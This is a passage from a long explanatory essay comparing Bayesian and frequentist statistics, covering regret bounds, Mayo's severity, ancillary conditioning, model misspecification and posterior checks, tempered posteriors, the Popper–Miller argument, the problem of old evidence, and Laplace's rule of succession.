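For a billion advisers, ln N is about 20.7, so the regret after 1,000 races is at most 102, or about 0.1 per race. After 100,000 races it is at most about 0.01 per race. These bounds hold even if a malicious bookmaker fixes the results.

According to Steinhardt, the frequentist assumes that at least one adviser is good and promises to do nearly as well as that adviser. The Bayesian promises to do at least as well as anyone else, but has to assume that the data came from the prior. He thinks this second assumption is hardly ever true, so something else must explain why Bayesian methods work when they do.

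But Bayesian methods can have worst-case guarantees too. Suppose the advisers give probabilities, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Steinhardt notes that the recommended strategy is then ordinary Bayesian updating. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on a billion forecasters gives any sequence of results at least a billionth of the probability that the best forecaster gave it, so the regret never exceeds 20.7, however long the sequence. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* extends the point to very large models. If the true process is in the model, there is a prior whose predictions are nearly as good as possible for every process in the model, not just on average. Yudkowsky, replying under Steinhardt's essay, said that Bayesianism is meant as a background theory that should be able to account for the success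 of any frequentist method. It can account for this one, though a frequentist will add that we chose the prior for its guarantee.

A criterion that considers only the worst case can also be too cautious to guide a choice. In *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*, a discussion of an earlier and milder essay by Steinhardt, one reader imagined a possible world where disaster follows whatever we do. Every action then has the same worst case, so the criterion gives us no reason to choose one over another. Steinhardt agreed, and thought the remedy would probably have to include some Bayesian ideas. Minimizing regret instead of loss helps here, because every action has zero regret in that world. His earlier essay recommended Bayesian methods when we have a good prior and care about average performance, and frequentist methods when we lack a good prior or need a guarantee.

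### Severity

Someone deciding whether to take the sleeping pill may not care how often statisticians err over their careers. Wasserman sums up the frequentist's aim as "Construct procedures with frequency guarantees". But Mayo, in *Comments on Wasserman's "what is Bayesian/frequentist inference?"*, warns against reducing frequentism to good long-run performance. She thinks error rates matter because they show how well a particular experiment has tested a particular claim.

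Her measure of this is *severity*. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if, were it false, the test would very probably have given a result that agreed with it less well. Suppose the 100 people who took the pill slept 0.2 hours longer on average, which is two standard errors above 0. If μ were 0, the average would have been below 0.2 in 97.7% of such experiments. If μ were negative, an average below 0.2 would have been even more probable. The claim that the pill works at all, meaning that μ is greater than 0, therefore passes with severity 0.977.

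Most people also want to know how well the pill works. The severity of the claim that μ exceeds some value m is the probability of an average no higher than 0.2 hours if μ were exactly m. This is 0.84 for the claim that μ is more than 0.1 hours, 0.50 for more than 0.2 and 0.16 for more than 0.3. Mayo calls a severity of 0.8 poor evidence, though a posterior probability of 0.8 might sound fairly encouraging. A severity of 0.84 is only slightly higher, and means that a pill with an effect of 0.1 hours would produce an average above 0.2 hours 16% of the time.

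The same calculation prevents the common mistake of concluding that a pill is useless because a result is not statistically significant. If the average had been 0.1 hours, which is not significant, the claim that μ is no more than 0 would have a severity of only 0.16. The data would, however, be good evidence that μ is no more than 0.3 hours, a claim with a severity of 0.977.

Mayo presents severity as an alternative both to assigning probabilities to hypotheses and to counting long-run errors. She illustrates it in *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018) with a water plant that must keep the average temperature of its discharge at or below 150 degrees. The figures match the pill's when measured in standard errors. She treats a high reading as evidence about the plant's current state, and not only as the result of a rule that seldom raises false alarms. In her words, "There's a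 good indication that it's not in compliance right now." Elsewhere in the example she accepts a severity of 0.84 as a good indication, though she calls 0.8 poor.

An anonymous reader pointed out that the severities in this example equal a Bayesian's posterior probabilities under a flat prior. The same is true of the pill, where a flat prior gives 0.977 and 0.84. Mayo replied that people can agree on the numbers and still disagree about what they mean. In *Irony and Bad Faith* she says there is no evidence that default priors chosen to match frequentist results yield either a rational degree of belief or an assessment of how well the claim has been tested.

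In other cases, severity and the Bayesian probability differ. The sceptical Bayesian with the prior centred on zero gives a probability of 0.92 to the claim that the pill works and only 0.50 to the claim that it adds more than 0.1 hours. The two measures can also differ if the company tried 20 pills and advertised the best. Even if none of them worked, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would average 0.2 hours or more, so the severity of the claim that the advertised pill works falls to 0.63. (For Mayo, stopping an experiment only when the result looks good lowers severity in a similar way.) A Bayesian with a separate flat prior for each pill would still give that claim a probability of 0.977 after seeing all 20 results. A more careful Bayesian would use a prior that links the pills, so that disappointing results for the other 19 lower the estimate for the advertised one. Such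 a prior can correct for the company's selection of the best result, but only if the analyst thinks to use it.

In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, Glymour argues that severity doesn't improve as data accumulate. If μ is exactly 0.1, the false claim that μ is more than 0.1 passes with severity of at least 0.95 in 5% of experiments, whether they include 100 people or a million. Glymour concludes that the required severity must rise with the sample size. But the problem arises only when μ is exactly 0.1. If μ is 0.09, the claim will almost never pass at that level in an experiment with a million people.

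Laurie, a reader of the water plant example, raised a harder problem. Mayo assumes that the temperature measurements follow a normal distribution. If we instead assume a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, and use the median in place of the mean, the temperature that triggers the alarm drops from 152 to about 151.5 degrees. Changing an assumption seems to have made the test more sensitive. Mayo answers that checking the assumptions is a separate task, which she calls auditing, and that until they pass there is at most an indication of severity. That is reasonable, but 100 measurements may not be enough to tell two similar distributions apart.

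### A 75% guarantee that is never 75% accurate

Bayesians have a simple example in which a valid error rate seems to be the wrong thing to report. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, takes it from his 1988 book with Robert Wolpert. An instrument measures an unknown number θ, and each reading is equally likely to be exactly 1 too high or 1 too low. We take two readings. If they differ, we report the number halfway between them. If they are the same, we subtract 1 from that reading and report the result.

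If the readings are 6 and 8, θ must be 7. If both are 8, θ may be 7 or 9, and the procedure picks 7. The readings differ half the time, and the procedure is then always right. When they match, it is right half the time. The procedure is therefore right 75% of the time whatever θ is, and by Neyman's definition its answer is a confidence set with 75% coverage. Yet once we have seen the readings, 75% is never a sensible figure. Berger calls it "a silly report once the data is at hand". A Bayesian who began by thinking 7 and 9 equally probable would report 100% if the readings differ and 50% if they match, without needing a special rule.

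Frequentists can say the same by *conditioning*, or calculating the error rate only over experiments that resemble the actual one in some relevant way. Here the relevant feature is the difference between the two readings. Its distribution doesn't depend on θ, which makes it an *ancillary statistic*. On its own it carries no information about θ, but it shows how informative the readings are. The long-run frequency with which the procedure is right is 100% among experiments in which the readings differ and 50% among those in which they agree.

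In a variant of a 1958 example by Cox, an employee is assigned at random either a new instrument, whose measurements have a variance of 1, or an old one, with a variance of 3. The average variance is 2, but few frequentists would disagree that an employee who can see that the instrument is new should report 1.

This reply preserves the error rate, but error rates alone don't require it. A statistician who always says "75%" is right 75% of the time, and one who says "100%" or "50%" as appropriate is also right as often as stated. So a frequentist needs a further principle, about which experiments to count as similar, to prefer the second, more informative report.

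The usual principle is to condition on an ancillary statistic, which can fix tests as well as confidence sets. Berger describes a test of whether θ is −1 or 1, using one measurement with a standard deviation of 1/2. The test chooses 1 if the measurement is 0 or higher, and it is wrong 2.3% of the time whichever value is true. A measurement of exactly 0 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it is no evidence either way, but the test still chooses 1, with an error rate of 2.3%. The measurement's distance from 0 has the same distribution under both hypotheses, so it is ancillary. When that distance is very small, the test is wrong about half the time, which is a much more sensible error rate to report. Without conditioning, Mayo's formula would give both hypotheses a severity of 0.977 when the measurement is 0, though she could reply that a measurement two standard deviations from each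 hypothesis doesn't agree with either.

But some problems have more than one ancillary statistic. The statistician Debabrata Basu considered estimating the correlation between paired measurements, such as the heights of 100 mothers and their daughters, on a scale where both groups are known to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mothers' heights alone have the same distribution whatever the correlation is, so they are ancillary. If we condition on them, a natural estimate is the sum of the products of the paired heights divided by the sum of the mothers' squared heights. The daughters' heights alone are also ancillary, and conditioning on them instead leads us to divide by the sum of their squared heights.

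Suppose the products add up to 60, the mothers' squares to 90 and the daughters' squares to 110. Conditioning on the mothers gives an estimate of 0.67, and conditioning on the daughters gives 0.55. The problem is symmetrical, so there is no reason to prefer either. The frequentist can't condition on both groups at once, because that would fix all the data and leave no frequencies to calculate. A Bayesian with a prior for the correlation doesn't have to choose, because the posterior depends on all the heights together. Berger says that Basu supported the usual applications of ancillary statistics and wanted to show only that they can't be the basis of a complete theory of inference.

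## The middle position: Bayesian methods without Bayesian philosophy

A Bayesian avoids Basu's puzzle, but the posterior is only as good as the model behind it. Many statisticians who use Bayesian methods every day assume that their models are false and want to find out where they fail. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) set out this view in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, where they treat the prior as an assumption, like the likelihood, that need not express anyone's beliefs. They argue that scientists should test both assumptions against data, and that scientists learn most when the model fails a test. Bayes' rule can't reveal such a failure by itself, because it only redistributes probability among the hypotheses already in the model.

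*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this position "falsificationist Bayesianism". The position owes much to Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting theories, and to Mayo's idea of severe tests.

### Nearly certain of a falsehood

Suppose a Bayesian's model allows a coin only two heads rates, 0.3 and 0.8, and gives each a prior probability of one half. The coin is in fact fair. This is a case of *misspecification*, meaning that no hypothesis in the model is true. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.3 against 0.8 by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and each tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. A head and a tail together multiply them by 1.3125. After n tosses, half of them heads, the odds in favour of 0.3 are therefore

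1.3125^(n/2) = exp(0.136n) to 1

With 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 800,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3. (About one run in ten has 57 or more heads, and the posterior favours 0.8 instead.) The Bayesian is coherent, so nobody can arrange a sure win. But anyone who buys tickets on heads at the Bayesian's price of 0.30 will gain 0.20 per toss on average.

The posterior moves towards 0.3 because that rate is closer to the truth as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average amount per toss by which the logarithm of the probability a hypothesis gives the data falls below the logarithm of the true probability. It is 0.087 for a rate of 0.3 and 0.223 for a rate of 0.8, a difference of 0.136. Gelman and Shalizi explain that, under fairly mild conditions, a posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Those hypotheses may still give badly wrong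 values for the quantities a scientist cares about.

If two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the posterior may never settle on one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a fair coin and a model that allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. In 10,000 tosses, heads and tails differ by at least 100 about a third of the time. The odds are then at least 10⁶⁰ to 1 for one hypothesis, though both are equally false. With more tosses, the odds could become just as high for the other.

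### Comparing real data with simulated data

The posterior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 add up to 1 however badly both rates fit, so they give no warning that anything is wrong. A *posterior predictive check* can. For the coin with rates of 0.3 and 0.8, it works like this:

1. Choose a feature of the data that the model ought to reproduce, such as the number of heads, which was 50.
2. Draw a heads rate at random from the posterior. It will almost always be 0.3.
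3. Simulate 100 tosses at that rate and count the heads.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and see how often the simulated count is at least 50.

The simulated counts average 30 and reach 50 only about once in 43,000 simulations. This frequency is a p-value, and such a low p-value is a strong reason to reject the model, even if the analyst has no replacement for it.

The result of the check depends on which feature of the data we choose. Suppose the analyst switches to a uniform prior over all heads rates, and the data are 50 heads in a row followed by 50 tails. The simulations easily reproduce the number of heads, but they switch between heads and tails about 49 times on average, while the real coin switched once. Only a check of the number of switches would reveal that the tosses aren't independent. Gelman and Shalizi recommend looking for errors that would spoil the particular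 conclusions we want to draw. They prefer graphs to p-values because a graph also shows how the model fails.

One of their examples is a study by Gelman and Gary King of how redrawing electoral districts affects bias towards one party in American state legislatures. Gelman and King began with the usual model, in which redistricting shifts the bias by the same amount everywhere. A graph showed that this was wrong. Biased legislatures tended to stay biased where the districts were unchanged, but the bias moved towards zero where they were redrawn, so the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias towards either party. The original model had only a single number for how far redistricting helped the Democrats or the Republicans. More data would have made that number more precise without revealing the real effect.

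Gelman and colleagues first modelled voting as if income had the same effect in every state. When that model failed, they let the effect vary, and found that rich and poor people's votes differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Bayesian methods made it possible to fit the second model even though few people in the smaller states had answered the survey. But the researchers never calculated the probability that any of their models was true.

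### Too many variables

A model with only two heads rates is unrealistic, but Grünwald and van Ommen showed that a standard regression model can also go badly wrong. They simulated data in which an outcome depended weakly on four variables, plus random noise. The Bayesian analysis averaged over 51 models, which used none of the 50 available variables, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. All the models assumed that the noise had the same variance for every observation. When this was true, the analysis worked very well.

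They then made the assumption false. For each observation, they tossed a coin to decide whether to make it "easy" by setting every variable and the outcome to zero. They doubled the noise variance for the other observations, so the overall variance stayed the same. The easy points lie exactly on the correct regression line, and the best of the 51 models is still the one with four variables.

Averaged over 30 runs, the squared prediction error up to the hundredth observation was about three times that of the best model, even though these points ought to have been harmless. The posterior favoured models with far too many variables, and the errors it predicted were too small. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when there were 100 variables to choose from. When the noise assumption held, the extra variables had made almost no difference.

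Averaging caused the problem. A mixture of many complicated models can make very confident predictions at zero and vaguer ones elsewhere, so it fits the uneven noise better than any single model could. Bayes' rule favors the mixture for this reason, even though the mixture predicts the average outcome badly. In one run, the mixture outperformed the best single model by so much that the Bayesian's own prior gave such an event a probability below e⁻³⁰, or one in ten trillion.

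Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the likelihood less weight. They raise it to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior, which gives a *tempered posterior*:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 means learning nothing from the data. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. It scores each hypothesis in the posterior separately and averages the scores, so bad hypotheses worsen the result even when the hypotheses predict well in combination. SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. Choosing η by a more conventional Bayesian method failed. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares several other ways to choose it.

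Tempering can't add a missing hypothesis, though. If the only candidate rates are 0.3 and 0.8 and η = 0.1, the odds in favor of 0.3 are 3.9 to 1 after 50 heads in 100 tosses, but after 500 heads in 1,000 they are back to 800,000 to 1.

The regression experiments are also a weaker objection to Bayesian inference than they may seem. Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen" and found smaller effects when the easy points varied a little. Several non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data. A plot of the data would also have shown that half the points were in one spot.

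### The committed Bayesian's replies

A committed Bayesian will say that the coin example shows only that the model was too small. With a uniform prior over all heads rates, 50 heads in 100 tosses give a posterior centred on 0.5. The statistician Mark Schervish argued in a 1995 textbook that anyone willing to consider hypotheses outside the model should add them and calculate the posterior over the larger set, which would leave no role for a separate test.

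Gelman and Shalizi widen their models too, but only after they have checked them and found what is missing. They think trying to include every possibility in advance is hopeless, if only because some hypotheses have not occurred to anyone. Even very flexible models make assumptions, such as independence, that are hard to defend except as approximations. For the regression problem, Grünwald and van Ommen say a wide enough model would have to include every possible mixture of normal distributions for the noise, which they call "clearly not practical".

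The committed Bayesian can answer that this is a human limitation and that an ideal reasoner would need no checks. Gelman and Shalizi might agree about the ideal reasoner, but they compare the Bayesian calculation to an agent working for a scientist. The agent can't doubt that one of the hypotheses is exactly true, while the scientist knows that probably none of them is.

Another reply is that a posterior predictive check uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Suppose we use the uniform prior and get 70 heads in 100 tosses. The posterior shifts towards 0.7, so about half the simulations have 70 heads or more, and the p-value is about 0.5. It would also be about 0.5 if we had got 60 heads. When the model is true, a calibrated p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of data sets, but this one hardly ever does. It is therefore no use as a test, and a value of 0.5 is no evidence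 that the model fits.

Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge that statisticians disagree about whether these checks are powerful enough and some have proposed alternatives. They say the p-value is still a valid posterior probability about new data, which gives it a meaning but doesn't make it calibrated. In the coin example the check is too lenient, so a very low p-value would still be a good reason to distrust the model.

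Simulating from the prior avoids using the data twice. Before any tosses, the model with rates of 0.3 and 0.8 gives a probability of about one in 1,800 to getting between 45 and 55 heads in 100, which a fair coin does 73% of the time. But this method is weak when the prior is vague. A uniform prior makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally probable, so no result would be surprising.

### Gelman answers himself

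In 2008, Gelman published objections to Bayesian inference in the voice of an imaginary opponent. He later wrote that they were sincere and that he thought statisticians had "largely" resolved them. He replied to them one by one in *Rejoinder* (Gelman, 2008).

Opponents of Bayesian methods may prefer unbiased estimates. Gelman replies with the example of estimating a woman's height from her mother's, in a population where mothers and daughters both average 160 cm, with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5. If the mother is 170 cm tall, the Bayesian estimate is 165 cm. The unbiased estimate, whose errors average zero for daughters of any given height, is 180 cm, which nobody would use.

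The opponent also quotes the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg, who said that a weak prior is pointless, a strong one makes new data pointless, and anything in between avoids the issue. Gelman replies that the same prior can be strong for one data set and weak for another. Suppose we are estimating rates of a rare cancer in American counties, and the prior has the same weight as data showing 20 cases among 400,000 people, a rate of 5 per 100,000. A county of 1,000 people with a single case has a raw rate of 100 per 100,000, but its Bayesian estimate is 5.2. A county of 4 million people with 400 cases has a raw rate of 10 and an estimate of 9.5.

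To the complaint that some Bayesians set the prior from the data and then use the data again, Gelman answers that this is often an approximation to a larger model that uses the data only once. (This is a different issue from using the data twice in a model check.)

Wasserman, commenting on the 2008 article, wrote that frequentist methods guarantee coverage and Bayesian methods don't. Gelman replied that physicists' past confidence intervals for physical constants had contained the true values less often than their stated confidence levels. The mathematics was correct, but the models left out systematic errors in the measurements. He expected Bayesian intervals would have done no better. So a misspecified model also weakens the frequentist guarantee, although frequentists can still say that their guarantee doesn't also depend on a prior.

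Gelman largely concedes one objection. His opponent asks why, if your subjective prior is so trustworthy, we can't just show you the data and ask for your subjective posterior. In the rejoinder, Gelman agrees that this "reveals a serious incoherence" in the subjective Bayesian framework. He instead treats Bayesian inference as an ideal, so that if the calculated posterior seems wrong to someone, they should re-examine the model.

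### The remaining holes

Twelve years later, Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, listed six problems. One was this incoherence of subjective priors. Four others were:

- Weak priors can lead to strong conclusions. If people taking the sleeping pill slept 0.1 hours longer on average, which is one standard error, a flat prior gives an 84% probability that the pill works. Gelman and Yao say that Bayesians who regularly bet at such odds would have gone broke long ago. The sceptical prior gives 76%.
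- Bayes factors can depend on details that barely affect the estimates. Widening the prior for a regression slope from a standard deviation of 10 to 1,000 can change a Bayes factor about a hundredfold while leaving the estimated slope almost the same.
- A standard way of scoring predictions can favour the wrong model. If a test kit reads 0 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise, a normal distribution can get a better average logarithmic score than the true probabilities, −0.27 against −0.33. The comparison is unfair because it sets a density against a probability, but the readings alone don't always show which is appropriate.
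- In quantum physics, when light passes through two open slits, the pattern on the screen is not the average of the patterns from each slit alone. A model that treats the slit as an unknown with a probability distribution therefore fails. A better model solves the problem, but it has to come from physics.

The sixth hole affects the middle position itself. Gelman and Yao think that any model will eventually fail in a way its makers did not foresee, and that statisticians must then change it. But the usual argument for Bayesian inference is that a person's conclusions are consistent because they all come from a single joint distribution. Someone who replaces the distribution whenever it fails a check gives up that consistency.

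In *Incoherence of Bayesian data analysis*, Gelman admits that his method needs a person outside the model to look at the graphs, and that he doesn't know how a computer or a brain could do without one. Gelman and Yao suggest that an automated statistician would need a separate "red team" to look for failures.

Sumpter (2026) argues in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* that Bayes' rule doesn't describe learning from data. Before the first toss, the model with rates of 0.3 and 0.8 determines what the Bayesian will believe after every possible sequence. The tosses only select one of those beliefs. For Sumpter, people really learn when they replace the whole system. In one of his examples, a family expects its football team to score from one shot in ten. The daughter then looks through her father's records and finds a pattern that none of them had considered. The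 team scores slightly less often just after a goal, at a rate of 0.0955 instead of 0.1005.

A committed Bayesian can accept this description and say that the purpose of the theory is to have a consistent plan for every outcome. The disagreement is about whether anyone could have a complete plan. Sumpter also thinks coherence is too weak a requirement, and borrows two more from the philosopher Donald Davidson. *Charity* means treating other people's beliefs as largely reasonable, as we do when we pool expert opinions to form a prior. *Triangulation* means checking beliefs against other people's and a shared world, for example by using data from similar cases. Both requirements count against Ruth's 0.999 probability of rain in the Sahara, even though it is coherent, but neither determines exactly which number should replace it.

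Gelman and Shalizi can change models without exposing themselves to a sure loss against David Lewis's bookmaker, who profits from people who plan to depart from Bayes' rule. The bookmaker needs a customer who will bet at the model's probabilities, and Gelman and Shalizi don't believe their models enough to do that. But this also means that the betting argument gives them no reason to use Bayes' rule. They use it because priors make estimates more stable and rich models easier to fit, which is a reason a frequentist could accept too.

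## The philosophers' case: support from evidence is not a probability

Gelman and Shalizi distrust the posterior because they doubt the model. The philosophers who deny that support from evidence is a probability would object even if the model were true and nobody disputed the prior.

### Popper and Miller's proof

Karl Popper held that evidence can refute a general theory but never support one. He thought scientists should look for theories with "high content", which say a great deal and are therefore improbable. Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, tried to show from the rules of probability that Bayesian support isn't induction.

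Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with a probability of 1/2 each, and we toss it twice. Let h be "both tosses land heads" and e be "the first toss lands heads". At the start, e has a probability of 3/4 and h has a probability of 5/8. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of h rises to 5/6, an increase of 5/24. This looks like induction, because seeing one head makes us more confident of another.

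Popper and Miller split h into two claims, "h or e" and "h or not e", which are together equivalent to h. In the example, "h or e" amounts to "the first toss lands heads". The other claim, "h or not e", amounts to "the second toss lands heads or the first lands tails". Learning e makes "h or e" certain, so its probability rises by 1/4. For "h or not e" we have

before: P(h or not e) = 1 − P(e) + P(h | e) × P(e)

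after: P(h or not e | e) = P(h | e)

Subtracting the first from the second gives a change of

−(1 − P(h | e)) × (1 − P(e))

Neither bracket can be negative, so the change is never positive. Here it is −1/6 × 1/4, or −1/24, and adding the rise of 1/4 gives the total of 5/24.

Popper and Miller did not count the rise in the probability of "h or e" as induction, because "h or e" follows deductively from e. They took "h or not e" to be everything in h that goes beyond e, because it is the weakest claim that yields h when added to e. Learning e never makes "h or not e" more probable. They concluded that all probabilistic support is "purely deductive", and called the result "completely devastating" to the idea that probability theory describes induction.

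The probability of "h or not e" falls because this claim, "the second toss lands heads or the first lands tails", can be true in two ways, and a head on the first toss rules out one of them. Most people would say that the part of h that goes beyond the first toss is "the second toss lands heads". We can also split h that way, and the probability of this part rises from 3/4 to 5/6.

Popper and Miller could object that this claim overlaps with the evidence, since both imply that there is at least one head. They could add that the two rises, 1/4 and 1/12, don't sum to 5/24. But *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) shows that requiring the parts to sum almost guarantees their conclusion. If the part that follows from e gains more support than h does, as it does here, the other part has to lose support, whatever measure we use.

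Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* adds that much of what a hypothesis implies follows only from the two parts together. For example, neither part alone implies "the second toss lands heads." Popper and Miller accepted that such consequences exist, but replied that evidence never raises the probability of a claim that shares no consequence with it. That is true, but it doesn't show that "h or not e" contains everything that goes beyond the evidence.

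Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, questions whether the rise in the probability of "h or e" is purely deductive. Suppose two people agree on all the logic but have different priors. For one, e raises the probability of h from 0.5 to 0.6, and for the other it lowers it from 0.7 to 0.6. The probability of "h or not e" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for both. The probability of "h or e" rises to 1 for both, but from 0.7 for the first person and from 0.9 for the second. The deductive relation is the same for both, so deduction alone can't explain why one gains confidence in h and the other loses it.

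The proof shows something odd about support, even though it doesn't refute induction. In the coin example, h implies "h or not e", yet the evidence raises the probability of h and lowers the probability of "h or not e". A consequence is always at least as probable as the claim that implies it, but here it gets less support. So if support is an increase in probability, it doesn't obey the rules of probability. Bayesians can accept this, because they already distinguish how probable a hypothesis is from how much the evidence has changed its probability.

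### Old evidence

Measuring support by a change in belief causes trouble when the evidence is already known. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounted for a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory had failed to explain. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than half a century, but physicists still counted it as strong evidence for the new theory.

Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesians can't explain this. If we are certain of e, then P(e) = 1 and P(h and e) = P(h), so P(h | e) = P(h). On this argument, the drift could not have raised anyone's probability for relativity. The debate that followed has produced a great deal of writing, according to *The problem of old evidence*, a post on a blog about Bayesian statistics.

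It doesn't help much to reply that nobody is completely certain of anything. If e has a probability of 0.999 and h implies e, learning e for certain raises the probability of h only from 0.1 to 0.1001. Some Bayesians reject this reply anyway. Kadane holds that an event has probability 1 once someone has observed it. Mayo, in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017), thinks this seems right if probability measures uncertainty. She once asked Kadane how subjective Bayesians then deal with old evidence, but got no answer.

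A better answer is to ask what we would have believed if we had not known about the drift. Suppose we would have given relativity a probability of 0.1, and a drift of that size a probability of 0.01 if relativity were false. Relativity implies the drift, so learning about the drift would have raised relativity's probability to about 0.92. Colin Howson defended an answer of this kind in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991).

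Statisticians do something similar all the time. After the student gets 9 of 12 cups right, they still calculate how probable that score was for each θ, and nobody sets the likelihood to 1 because the score is known. In *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, the astronomer William Jefferys says Glymour's argument contains "an elementary error".

The answer works less well for someone who thinks of probabilities as a person's actual beliefs. To forget the drift, we might also have to forget the observations from which astronomers calculated it, and it isn't obvious where to stop. Someone who had never heard of the drift might not have heard of relativity either. The statistician avoids these questions by taking the likelihood from a model, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

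Daniel Garber suggested that the new evidence in 1915 was Einstein's discovery that his theory implied the drift, which was already known. Before the calculation, Einstein might have given relativity a probability of 0.1. Its prediction was certain to match the known drift if the theory was true, and might have had one chance in twenty of matching if it was false. Finding the match would then have raised the probability to 0.69.

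But under the usual theory Einstein would have had nothing to discover, because the theory requires *logical omniscience*. He would already have been certain of every logical truth, including what each hypothesis implies. The same requirement makes it incoherent to be only fairly confident of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Garber relaxed the requirement by treating "h implies e" as a separate claim that a person can be unsure of. Howson later argued that this approach can't solve the problem, even in a newer version by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson. Garber's approach explains why Einstein became more confident in 1915, but not why the drift still supports relativity for a physicist who has known about the calculation for years.

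*Against strong bayesianism* uses a fictional dialogue to poke fun at the ideal of omniscience. Alice hears that she has reason to take Bayesianism seriously because much of what she already considers good reasoning is approximately Bayesian. She answers that an ideal Bayesian doesn't update on old evidence, so she shouldn't either. Bob, the Bayesian, replies that ignoring old evidence makes sense only for someone who has already worked out all its consequences. He is right, but working out consequences is a large part of reasoning, and Bayes' rule doesn't tell us how to do it.

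### The probability of a law

Even a logically omniscient Bayesian may be unable to confirm a law of nature. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated sunrises like the cups of tea, with an unknown chance θ of success each day and a uniform prior. After n successes and no failures, the probability of another success is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the *rule of succession*. Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident.

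The law that the sun always rises is the claim that θ is exactly 1. A uniform prior gives positive probability to ranges of values but zero to any single value, so the law has probability zero at the start, and no number of sunrises can raise it. The probability that the sun will also rise on each of the next m days is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After Laplace's 5,000 years, the chance of another 5,000 years without a failure is only even, and the probability shrinks towards zero as m grows.

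A Bayesian may be content with approximate laws. The same posterior gives an 84% probability that the sun fails to rise on fewer than one day in a million. But scientists often seem to confirm exact laws, so Harold Jeffreys proposed putting half the prior on θ = 1 and spreading the other half uniformly. If the law is true, n successes are certain. If it is false, the uniform part gives them a probability of 1/(n + 1). The Bayes factor for the law is therefore n + 1, and its posterior probability is

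(n + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's formula, but it now gives the probability of the law itself and not just of the next sunrise. After ten sunrises that probability is 11/12, and a single failure would reduce it to zero.

Costa objects that the half is arbitrary and that no data could give us a reason to choose it. The choice matters, because if the law had started with a probability of one in a million, it would have reached only about 1 in 91,000 after ten sunrises and 65% after Laplace's 5,000 years. Sometimes we have a reason for a large prior. If a magician hands us a coin, we might well give a substantial probability to its having two heads. But it is much harder to say where the prior for a law of nature should come from.

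Popper had another objection, based on a result he called "shattering". *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with swans. Suppose we observe swans only in Raleigh, North Carolina. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. Both imply that we will see only white swans, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes, however many we see.

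Bayesians would reply that evidence can't separate hypotheses that predict it equally well, and that we should look at swans elsewhere. A frequentist test couldn't separate them in Raleigh either. But the Bayesian's preference for the simpler hypothesis then comes entirely from the prior. Justifying that preference is the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century when he asked what entitles us to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones.

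Martin and colleagues try to do without a prior. They give each value of θ a *possibility*, which is a kind of p-value. It is the probability, if that value is true, of a result that fits it no better than the actual result. The possibility of a range is the highest possibility of any value in it, not the sum. The support for a claim is 1 minus the possibility of its negation, so a claim and its negation can both have zero support.

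After ten sunrises in a row, θ = 0.9 has a possibility of 0.42, and every lower value has less. The claim that θ is above 0.9 therefore has a support of 0.58. Laplace's posterior gives it a probability of 0.69. The law has a possibility of 1, but so does θ = 0.99, so the support for the law is zero. More sunrises can't change this, because some values just below 1 will always have a possibility of 1. A law that hasn't been refuted therefore still gets no support, much as Popper thought it should.

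To predict the next sunrise, Martin and colleagues choose the estimate that minimizes a cautious measure of expected error. After ten sunrises, it lies between Laplace's 0.917 and the 0.955 that follows from Jeffreys's default prior for θ (not his prior with half the weight on the law). They see it as an advantage that they don't have to choose between two priors that are both meant to express ignorance.

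They also show that the support for "h or not e" can rise on their measure, whereas its probability can't rise in Popper and Miller's proof. This result is weaker than it seems, because every claim that isn't a logical truth starts with zero support and so can't lose any.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Jeffreys could give a law half the prior probability because he knew which law he was considering, but nobody in 1900 could have given general relativity a prior because nobody had formulated it yet. In *Problem of Old Evidence*, Demski observes that Bayesians typically deal with old evidence by pretending that all hypotheses were available from the start.

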